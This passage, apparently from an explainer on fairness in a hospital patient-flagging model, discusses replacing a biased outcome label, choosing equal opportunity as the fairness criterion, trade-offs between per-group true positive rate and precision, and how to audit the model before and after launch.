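The hospital should therefore replace the label before it chooses a fairness method. Clinicians can review a random sample of records and judge who needed extra care, and the hospital can train a new model on those judgments. The records may also have gaps. Islam and colleagues note that African-American patients are more likely to attend clinics with less accurate documentation, so the reviewers may need to examine or interview some patients.

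Equal opportunity suits this use because missing a sick patient is much worse than an unnecessary review. Equalized odds might require the hospital to flag some patients at random or miss more sick patients in the better-served group, and either would be hard to defend. If the flag assigned scarce beds instead of reviews, the case for a single cut-off based on accurately measured need would be stronger.

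Suppose the new model, with one cut-off, flags 80% of majority patients who need care and 70% of minority patients who do. Among 1,000 minority patients, it flags 70 of the 100 who need care and 90 who do not. Lowering the cut-off for this group might add 10 patients who need care and 50 who don't. TPR would be 0.80 in both groups, but precision for minority patients would fall from 0.44 to 0.36. The hospital has to decide whether flagging ten more patients who need care is worth fifty unnecessary reviews, and nurses should know that flags for minority patients have become less reliable. If the hospital is not allowed to use separate cut-offs, it can lower the shared one. This would flag more patients who need care in both groups but may not close the gap.

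Before relying on the flags, the hospital can run the model silently and compare its output with clinicians' judgments. After launch, it also needs to review some unflagged patients, or it won't find the ones the model missed. Of 10,000 minority patients, about 7,800 would go unflagged, and about 200 of those would need care. Reviewing a random 800 of the unflagged patients would find about 20 of the 200. The estimated TPR would be 0.80, but the true value could plausibly be between 0.74 and 0.87. Reviewing more patients just below the cut-off, and weighting the results accordingly, would probably narrow that range.

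The reviewers should not know which patients the model flagged. The hospital then compares the TPR of the live flags between groups, and separately checks who received extra care, since nurses may respond differently to the same flag. It should repeat both measurements after any change to the model or the patient population. For example, an epidemic could change the TPR if it brings different symptoms, though an increase in the number of sick people alone need not.
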